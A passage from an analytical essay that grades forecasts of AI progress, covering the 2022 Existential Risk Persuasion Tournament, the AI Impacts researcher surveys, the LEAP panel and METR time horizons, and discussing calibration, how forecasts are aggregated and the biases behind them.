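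A count of zero disasters is informative when there have been enough trials. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth and other bodies for billions of years with more energy than the Large Hadron Collider can produce. Physicists' main argument for the collider's safety is that those bodies have survived, not that the collider has run for a few years without a disaster. Most new technologies have no such natural experiment. Precautions also make a count of zero harder to interpret. Programmers spent years repairing software before 2000, and nobody knows what would have failed without those repairs. And if a disaster would leave no survivors, the count will always be zero, because nobody would be left to record one.

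## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The forecasts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) included probabilities, unlike most old technology forecasts and project budgets. They covered several technologies and came from two kinds of forecaster. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved.

### An earlier contest on AI

AI progress surprised one group of forecasters during the tournament. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used the platform Hypermind to commission forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from secondary-school to postgraduate level.

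For mid-2022, the forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH, but the best system reached 50.3%. Steinhardt (2023) writes in *AI forecasting two years in* that the results on both MATH and MMLU lay in the far right tail of the forecast distributions. Nearly all the progress on MATH came from one system, Minerva, which raised the record from 7% to 50%. A participant recalled in the discussion under Steinhardt's post that Hypermind's website had limited how wide a distribution anyone could enter. That limit may have made the intervals too narrow, but it wouldn't explain a central forecast of 12.7%.

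Forecasters in the same contest also erred in the other direction. Jacob Steinhardt noted that they had expected too much progress on robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working when someone alters its inputs to fool it (quoted in the wiki page *Jacob Steinhardt*).

Some forecasters corrected themselves quickly. In July 2022, after Minerva, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH record in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The Metaculus community did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information. Their MATH distribution included the actual result, but their MMLU distribution again ended far below it.

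*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this tournament to argue that researchers should find out which kinds of forecaster predict AI best before deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust. The tournament provides little evidence for such a ranking because the 2023 comparison is based on only two benchmarks.

### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. About half of the participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons or existential risk in general. The institute has published conflicting figures for the exact split. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while a 2025 post on X by the institute gives 89 superforecasters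 and 80 experts.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then superforecasters discussed their forecasts with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Later, each team of superforecasters merged with a team of experts, and the members debated and revised their forecasts again. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) counts 59 questions, while the institute counts 172, presumably because many questions covered more than one date. On many of the numeric questions, participants gave the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of their forecasts, so readers can check the width of the forecasts as well as their medians.

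For questions about 2024 and 2030, the institute promised prizes for accuracy once the answers were known. It couldn't do that for questions about 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what other participants will forecast. In theory, someone who expects the others to think carefully will do best by thinking carefully too. But the method rewards people for correctly predicting the prevailing opinion even when that opinion is wrong. The institute also offered bonuses for written arguments that persuaded others.

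The experts who finished may not represent their fields. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some expert medians also come from very few people. Nine AI experts forecast when advanced AI would arrive, and five answered a related question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability.

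### The AI results

The table gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to four AI results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. QuALITY is a benchmark of questions about long passages of text.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
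| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The first three rows are ambiguous because the institute's summary describes them as probabilities of the "achieved outcomes", which could mean the chance of scoring at least that well or the chance of scoring within a range around the result. If it means a range, even an excellent forecaster would assign it a low probability. For example, a forecaster whose median is exactly right, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, would give a probability of about 20% to a range five points wide around the result and about 8% to a range two points wide.

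The percentiles Steinhardt reports for MATH favour the "at least" reading. The AI experts' median for 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. If the upper half of their distribution had the shape of a normal curve, they gave a 21.4% chance to a score of 87% or more. A record of 87% at some point in 2024 is plausible, since a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code had reached 84.3% by August 2023.

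The experts' forecast fits the result less well if the deadline was later. According to the institute's post on X, the benchmark questions were about June 2025, but Steinhardt says they were about 2024. Barnett (2021) asked a similar question on Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, about the best result by the start of 2025, and the answer was 94.8%. The experts' distribution for 2024 gave a score that high only about a 5% chance. The rules matter too. In the discussion under Steinhardt's post, someone who had helped collect the human scores on MATH objected to counting the 84.3%, because the questions assumed that nobody had a calculator.

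Whichever reading is right, the superforecasters clearly expected too little progress. In the first stage, their 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%, and the record had passed that by June 2023. They hadn't allowed for Minerva, which appeared at about the time the first forecasts were due. Running out of time may explain some of this, and the superforecasters raised their forecasts in later stages.

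They also seem to have expected slow growth in what companies would spend on training AI. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, their answers implied that spending would grow by 6% to 11% a year, and those of the tournament's experts implied 6% to 20%. The research group Epoch AI put the figure at 34% to 91%.

The Olympiad question is less ambiguous. Participants forecast the year in which an AI would win gold, so 2.3% is probably the chance that superforecasters gave to a win in 2025 or earlier. A prediction market page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, quotes two higher forecasts from an earlier debate. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave gold by 2025 a chance of 8%, about the same as the tournament's experts, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for his warnings about AI, gave it at least 16%.

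The 2025 gold medal was a modest advance over what AI systems could already do. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that earlier systems could solve easy and medium Olympiad problems, and that the new ones mainly solved them more reliably. Only one problem that year was hard, and the systems failed to solve it. Gold therefore depended partly on the mix of problems, and a harder exam might have delayed it. The superforecasters' larger mistake was underestimating the three years of progress that made gold possible.

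If the probabilities in the table do mean "at least this much progress", a calibrated forecaster's probabilities would average about 50% over many questions. With four independent questions, an average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% would occur by chance about 1 time in 1,000, and one as low as the experts' 24.6% about 1 time in 25. But the four results were not independent, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all of them. If they had been perfectly correlated, the chances would be about 1 in 10 for the superforecasters and 1 in 4 for the experts. The superforecasters' medians for AI were probably too low, since every miss was an underestimate. The evidence that the experts' medians were too low is weaker.

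### Hydrogen and carbon capture

Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, which was 1.7 times the superforecasters' median forecast and more than twice the experts'.

The forecasts for direct air capture, in which machines remove carbon dioxide from ordinary air, were much further off. The median superforecaster predicted that these plants would capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The plants captured 0.01 million tonnes, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount. The technology had made little progress, which is one of the two kinds of extreme result in the original complaint about technology forecasts.

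The institute's summary reports the AI errors as probabilities and the climate errors as medians, so the two aren't directly comparable. The probability that the superforecasters gave to so little carbon capture depends on the width of their distribution. If it was a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, with a 90% interval from a tenth of the median to ten times the median, they gave a chance of about 0.7% to 0.01 million tonnes or less. That is lower than the 2.3% they gave to the Olympiad gold. If the interval on the same curve ran from a hundredth of the median to a hundred times the median, the chance was about 11%.

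The experts predicted more technological progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. If they had simply known more, they would probably have done better on both, so their advantage on AI may come partly from general optimism about technology. However, the AI and climate experts were different people, and the AI experts may have had real knowledge that the climate experts lacked.

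The AI and climate results fit better than any of the market data with the claim that forecasts cluster around moderate outcomes, because forecasters missed in opposite directions in the two fields. But the errors within each field are closely related. Hydrogen and carbon capture both depend on companies building expensive plants on schedule, and the AI results all depended on language models. The tournament therefore provides closer to two observations than six for judging whether forecast distributions are too narrow across technologies.

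### Why simple rules did well

The institute also compared the participants with two rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Many of the 38 questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen, such as those involving nuclear or biological weapons. On such questions, forecasters who depart from these rules will usually lose a little accuracy.

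Suppose a forecaster answers 20 questions about independent events that each have a 2% chance of happening. A calibrated forecaster assigns each event a probability of 2%, while the no-change rule assigns 0%. There is a 67% chance that none of the events will happen, in which case the rule gets a perfect Brier score of zero and beats the forecaster, who scores 0.0004 on each question. The forecaster's expected score is still slightly better, at 0.0196 compared with 0.0200 for the rule.

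Under the log score, the no-change rule would receive an infinite penalty if any of the events happened. It beat people over two or three years in which none did, but that is no evidence that the rule is a good guide to extreme outcomes. The result mainly shows how rarely a short tournament tests small probabilities.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median was more accurate than the no-change rule, but no evidence that it was more accurate than extending the trend.

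Averaging forecasts reduces the errors that differ from person to person, but not the errors that people share. For example, suppose forecasts of a benchmark score are 10 points too low on average, and individual forecasts vary around that average with a standard deviation of 15 points. One person's expected squared error is 10² + 15² = 325. For the average of 80 independent people, it is 10² + 15²/80, or about 103. Nearly all of that comes from the shared error, so adding more people would hardly reduce it. If almost everyone in 2022 underestimated language models, no method of averaging their forecasts would have corrected the mistake.

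The two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst of the tournament's groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Knowledge or forecasting skill therefore improved accuracy, but neither was enough to make forecasts more accurate than a trend line.

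### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The tournament's long-run forecasts attracted more attention than its short-run ones. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median expert gave 6%. The gap was widest on AI, where the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%.

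The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So the more accurate forecasters did not consistently side with one group, which would have been some reason to believe that group.

This is weak evidence that skill and beliefs about risk are unrelated. Even if all 169 participants were included, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Luck also has a large effect on scores from 38 questions, which makes any real relationship look weaker. If luck accounted for 70% of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.27 between skill and belief would appear as only 0.15.

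The resolved questions were also poorly suited to settling this dispute. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. If participants agree about the next two years but disagree about 2100, the outcomes of those two years can't show whose forecasts are more accurate.

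Karger and colleagues report that neither group moved the other much in four months of argument, despite the rewards for persuasion. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they could not be proved wrong until far in the future. The format may also have contributed. In comments under the institute's announcement, participants wrote that replies could take more than a week and that other people's notes were often hasty.

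Participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. This pattern favours the lower estimates, but skill at predicting opinions can't show that those opinions were right. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated others' estimates, which would lower their scores for predicting forecasts whether or not they were right about AI.

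The superforecasters' errors on AI probably explain only part of their low extinction estimate. When the institute asked them to suppose that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate, to over 1.5%, so expecting slow progress had kept it down. But the new figure was probably still well below 3%, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about what powerful AI would do rather than when it would arrive.

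The small probabilities were also unstable. In a survey after the tournament, which Hadshar describes, 78 superforecasters gave a median chance of 3.75% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but a median of 3% that it would do so by 2100. The period to 2100 includes the period to 2070, so at least some of them gave inconsistent answers. In a separate survey of the public, changing the answer format moved estimates of extinction risk by a far larger factor.

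More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a median chance of 1%, and the five AI experts gave 9%. If he has affirmed it, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one. Otherwise it will favour the superforecasters' forecast by only 1.09 to one (99% to 91%), which would be very little evidence about which group had the better probability.

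## Surveys of AI researchers

Only nine AI experts in the 2022 tournament forecast when advanced AI would arrive. AI Impacts, the group that measured jumps in technological progress, has asked far more people similar questions. It surveys researchers who publish at leading AI venues, and its questions have hardly changed since the first survey in 2016, so we can compare the forecasts over time. According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 352 people answered in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026.

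The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The term means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 60. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) combined the 2023 answers into a single forecast. They fitted a gamma distribution, a curve that starts at zero and can have a long right tail, to each person's three points. For each future year, they then took the mean of the fitted probabilities that the milestone would have been reached by then. The survey's headline date is the year in which this mean passes 50%.

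The second step matters much more than the first. Suppose three researchers give a 50% chance of success within 6, 25 and 80 years respectively, and their fitted curves imply chances of 90%, 10% and 2% within 10 years. The mean is 34% and the median is 10%. Within 60 years, the three chances are about 100%, 90% and 35%, so the mean is 75% and the median is 90%. The median is lower than the mean in the early years and higher later, so it makes the group look more certain.

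In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found this pattern for every milestone he checked in the 2023 data. It appears even in the raw answers, before curve fitting. The table shows probabilities from the respondents whom AI Impacts asked about fixed numbers of years. "All occupations" refers to a separate question about when machines could do every human job.

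| Chance of success within | All tasks, mean | All tasks, median | All occupations, mean | All occupations, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18% | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| 20 years | 35% | 30% | 12% | 2% |
| 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 55% | 50% | 25% | 10% |

For tasks, the mean is nearly twice the median at 10 years but only slightly higher at 40. For occupations, the mean is six times the median at 20 years. The two measures therefore give quite different estimates of how likely researchers think a very early arrival is. Adamczewski preferred the median but had very little confidence that it was an improvement.

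Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would give a useless estimate. When AI Impacts asked for the number of years until a 50% chance of automating all occupations, the median answer was 70, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to about 784,000.

The choice of distribution made little difference. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. In one bad fit, the respondent had given a 90% chance of success within 150 years, and the fitted curve implied 99.98%. But most fits were acceptable, and the group forecast barely changed when Adamczewski replaced them with flexible curves that matched every answer exactly.

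### The move from 2060 to 2047

In the 2016 survey, the group forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey, then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for automating all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116.

The forecast waits for a 10% and a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence both shrank by roughly 40%. The 10% date moved only from 2029 to 2027, but that took it from seven years after the survey to four. The 50% date went from about 38 years after the survey to 24.

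The median forecast stayed at about 2060 from 2016 to 2022. Six years without the milestone should have moved it later, because they ruled out the earliest dates that researchers had thought possible. Researchers who kept the same date must have seen some progress that they hadn't expected.

Their forecasts for particular tasks changed less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 of the same tasks in 2022 and 2023. The predicted dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average change was one year. The Decoder's *A survey of 2778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* highlighted one of the larger changes, from about 2038 to about 2030 for an AI-written bestseller.

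Forecasts could have changed between surveys partly because different people answered. AI Impacts drew respondents from two publication venues in 2022 and six in 2023, although Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on the forecasts. But respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others did. Asking the same people twice shows more clearly whether they have changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) did this by matching answers given three years apart, which its authors believed was the first such attempt, but its sample of 49 people was too small to detect any but a large change.

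We also don't know how well the respondents represent the field. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) pointed out that only 15% of the researchers contacted had replied, and that those who worry little about AI may not have opened the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the related concern that such surveys attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

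The December 2024 results continued the trend, at least by AI Impacts' own summary, which describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought". But one of the survey's forecasts for mathematics moved later.

### How the wording changes the date

The 13-year move is small compared with the difference between forecasts for tasks and for occupations. In 2023 the 50% date was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, a gap of 69 years. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job.

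Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap. The two sets of questions differ in other ways. Only the questions about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The questions about occupations first asked about four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then asked respondents to name a job that machines would take over last. Thinking about specific jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Some respondents may also have answered about adoption, despite instructions not to.

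A second experiment varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. The same effect had appeared in the earlier surveys. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight to reach the headline date of 2047.

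These differences make the surveys hard to grade, even in principle. If machines become able to do everything in 2040, that date would be slightly before the middle of the forecast for tasks and would surprise few people. But it would be close to the 10% point of the forecast for occupations, so people could cite it as proof that experts had badly underestimated AI. Comparing the 2022 and 2023 surveys is safer because the wording stayed the same.

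Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported a date for tasks or occupations. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one gave both. He merged the answers to the two questions into a single forecast. Using the median instead of the mean, the merged forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The published forecast for tasks alone reaches the same probabilities in 2031, 2047 and 2110.

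### Uncertain people or people who disagree

The group forecasts are wide. The one for tasks takes 79 years to go from 20% to 80%, and the one for occupations doesn't reach 80% until 2843. It would be natural to conclude that AI researchers are very unsure about the future, and so are not guilty of overprecision. But averaging can produce a wide curve from people who are each quite sure of themselves. If we measure width by variance,

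variance of the group forecast = average variance of each person's forecast + variance between people's mean forecasts

The first term is personal uncertainty and the second is disagreement. If a hundred people all give a 50% chance of success by 2050, the group's forecast is 50%. It is also 50% if half say 0% and half say 100%. The group's Brier score is 0.25 in both cases, but the average individual's score is 0.25 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, where half the people will be completely wrong. A well-calibrated group forecast is therefore little evidence of whether its members are calibrated.

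Respondents to the 2023 survey disagreed widely about when machines would be able to do human work. Adamczewski found that one large cluster put the chance that machines would be able to do all occupations by 2080 or 2100 near 0%, and another put it near 100%. Opinion about tasks was less polarised but still varied widely. Among people who answered the fixed-probabilities form of the question, the middle 70% gave dates from 7 to 50 years away for a 50% chance. Differences in wording can't explain that range, because all these people saw the same question.

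*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a panel of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute questions repeatedly about AI. Across all the questions, about half of the total variation came from experts' uncertainty in their own forecasts and about half from disagreement between experts. If the same holds for the AI Impacts surveys, the standard deviation of a typical respondent's own forecast is about 70% of the group's.

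The respondents may not realise how much their forecasts differ. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence, 44% said not much and only 10% said a lot. The published charts can add to this impression of agreement. The narrow band around the group forecast shows the statistical uncertainty in the mean, which is small because the sample is large, but a casual reader could take it for the range of expert opinion. A band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would cover nearly the whole chart.

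Many individual forecasts also have no early tail. At least half the respondents who were given fixed years put the chance of automating all occupations within ten years at 0%. Some probably meant "very unlikely", but a literal 0% is the same mistake as the price floors in the solar models. The group's 6% comes entirely from the other respondents, so the group forecast has an early tail only because respondents disagreed.

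### Scoring the milestones

Nobody can grade the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence yet, but the surveys also cover narrower tasks, and the dates forecast for some of these have passed. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Levermore (2023) graded the 2016 forecasts against what AI could do by February 2023. The Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the uninformed baseline of 0.25. To test whether the forecast dates were too late or too early, he shifted them in both directions. Making every milestone take 1.5 times as long worsened the score to 0.26, and making them come sooner by the same factor worsened it to 0.29. So the 2016 forecasts had no large bias in either direction as of February 2023. Levermore warns that some of his judgements about what counted as success were subjective.

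The writer Scott Alexander came to a similar conclusion in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. After reviewing the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey, he found it hard to call the overall forecast anything but "just right". He thought much less of the 2022 survey, in which researchers often misjudged things that AI could already do. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* noticed that ChatGPT reached several milestones within months that the 2022 researchers had put about five years away.

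The table gives examples from four surveys. Each forecast is the date by which the group gave the task an even chance of being feasible.

| Task | Survey | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds | 2016 | about 2019 | Late: not done by early 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2016 | about 2022 | Late: not done by early 2023 |
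| Write a good high-school essay | 2016 | about 2026 | Early: 2022 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2022 | about 2027 | Early: 2024 at the latest |
| Solve a long-open mathematical problem | 2023 | about 2050 | Early: 2026 |
| The same | December 2024 | about 2054 | Early: 2026 |

Three of the five tasks came early and two late, but this count exaggerates how often researchers' forecasts were too late. A task forecast for the 2030s can already count as early if AI has done it, but it can't count as late until its forecast date has passed. Old technology forecasts had the opposite problem, because events that never happened had no timing error to measure. Levermore's method avoids this by grading every milestone as of a fixed date, whether or not AI had reached it.

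The largest miss by far was the forecast of when AI would solve long-standing unsolved mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the survey's median of about 2054 with what AI had done by October 2026, less than two years after the researchers answered. By then AI had solved hundreds of important open problems and seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem. The 2023 survey had put the task 27 years away, at about 2050. If the two figures are comparable, researchers delayed their forecast by about four years shortly before AI did the task.

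The 2023 forecast for high-level machine intelligence reached 10% after 4 years, 20% after 8 and 50% after 24, which is close to a constant chance of about 3% a year. If the mathematical forecast of December 2024 had the same shape, its median of 29 or 30 years implies a little over 2% a year, or about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. A solution that early was therefore an extreme outcome, but the group had not ruled it out. A calibrated group would see one such surprise in every 25 forecasts, and this survey series covers dozens of tasks.

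The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did better. In 2025, their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. But helping is easier than solving, and the panel had seen several more months of progress, so we can't tell from the forecasts which group had better judgement.

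## Forecasts of AI capabilities in 2025 and 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave this 60% forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute started the panel in June 2025 to collect AI forecasts that it could grade later, and its *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year survey. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. The experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

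Panelists get five or six questions about once a month, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys. The institute uses proper scoring rules to award prizes for accuracy, which earlier surveys of AI researchers did not offer. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of the experts who answered, compared with 14% of those invited, but reweighting the answers for this and other differences hardly changed the results.

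On most numeric questions, panelists give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. If they are calibrated, a quarter of outcomes should land above the 75th percentile, so an outcome above it is not necessarily extreme. "Upper quartile" can mean either a panelist's own 75th percentile or the 75th percentile of all the panelists' median forecasts. For the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median expert forecast was 18%. The typical expert's own 75th percentile was 28%, while a quarter of experts gave medians of 30% or more.

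### Five forecasts and what happened

The table compares some of the panel's forecasts with outcomes. Todd reports most of the outcomes. FrontierMath is a set of maths problems that might take a doctoral student several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard programming problems. METR's time horizon measures how long a software task AI can complete. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

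| Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome | Above the upper quartile too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Experts: 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | Yes, even for 2030 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Experts: 14% by the end of 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 | Not for 2030, when a quarter of superforecasters expected 60% or more |
| METR 80% time horizon | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026, perhaps 7 by November | Unclear |
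| US work hours assisted by generative AI | Most panelists: about 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Probably not |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Unclear |

All five errors are in the same direction, but the questions are not a fair sample. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, chose them for an article arguing that almost everyone had underestimated AI. The errors are also not independent, because better models tend to raise both benchmark scores and sales.

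The clearest miss was on FrontierMath. The best score was 19% when the experts answered, and only 23% of them gave a median of 90% or more for 2030. The score reached 94% in 2026, four years early and above the upper quartile of their medians for 2030. Someone who expected 75% by the end of 2030 presumably expected much less by 2026, so this was probably an extreme outcome for most of the panel. Todd had forecast 32% by the end of 2026, which was more than most panelists, but the score reached 40% by the end of 2025.

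The LiveCodeBench result is noisier because the set had only 15 problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the experts' median forecast for 2030. A reader pointed out under the post that the four leading models had previously solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the official record rose from 7% to 33%, while the number of problems solved by at least one model rose only from three to five.

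The panel may have underpredicted AI-assisted work mainly because its baseline was too low. The institute showed panelists a baseline of 2%, taken from an early version of a research paper. A later version gave a range for November 2024 with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 5.7% outcome comes from a comparable series, the share grew by about 40% in a year, while the panelists had expected it to double. The outcome was also well within the spread of the experts' forecasts. Murphy and colleagues pooled the experts' distributions for the end of 2025 and found a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. If the pooled distribution was lognormal with a median of 4%, the outcome was at about its 66th percentile.

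Revenue grew faster than the superforecasters expected, but some panelists expected even faster growth. Todd's median revenue forecast for the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he thinks may be his only forecast that turns out too high.

### The METR time horizon

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task at which an AI should succeed with a given reliability, where length means the time a human expert needs. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR estimates it:

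1. Human experts do a set of software tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. The AI attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The task length at which the curve passes 50% is the 50% horizon, and the length at which it passes 80% is the 80% horizon.

The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. GPT-5's were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to figures posted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The odds of success fall from 4 to 1 at the shorter length to even at the longer, which is about two and a half doublings, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds by a little over 40% on average. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends using the 80% horizon to decide how much work to give an AI without review.

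LEAP's forecasts of the 80% horizon appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

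The experts' median implied that the horizon would double about every 7 months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives a similar long-run doubling time of about 210 days, but found that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025. At that faster rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours would have grown to about 5.6 hours by the end of 2026. Todd forecast 6 hours, with a range of roughly 5 to 9.

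METR updated its measurements on 20 November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to The Information's report of the main figures, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length was doubling every 3.6 months. If that refers to a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as GPT-5's, the 80% horizon was about 7 hours, twice the experts' median.

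In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who followed these measurements closely and now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the 50% horizon at the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. A week-long horizon of 40 hours in November would be close to her 80th percentile, so she underestimated progress but had given a horizon at least that long a reasonable probability, about 20%.

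The estimates are uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks and few of the remaining ones were long enough to test it. The low end is only slightly above the previous record of about five hours, while the high end is well beyond Cotra's 80th percentile. METR has since added much longer tasks, so the November figures are not strictly comparable with those people were forecasting.

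### Graded surveys of yearly predictions

Forecasters in an earlier survey had no general tendency to underestimate benchmark scores, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Around the end of 2024, 421 people, recruited mostly by the website AI Digest, forecast the state of AI a year later.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
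|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (an expert solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
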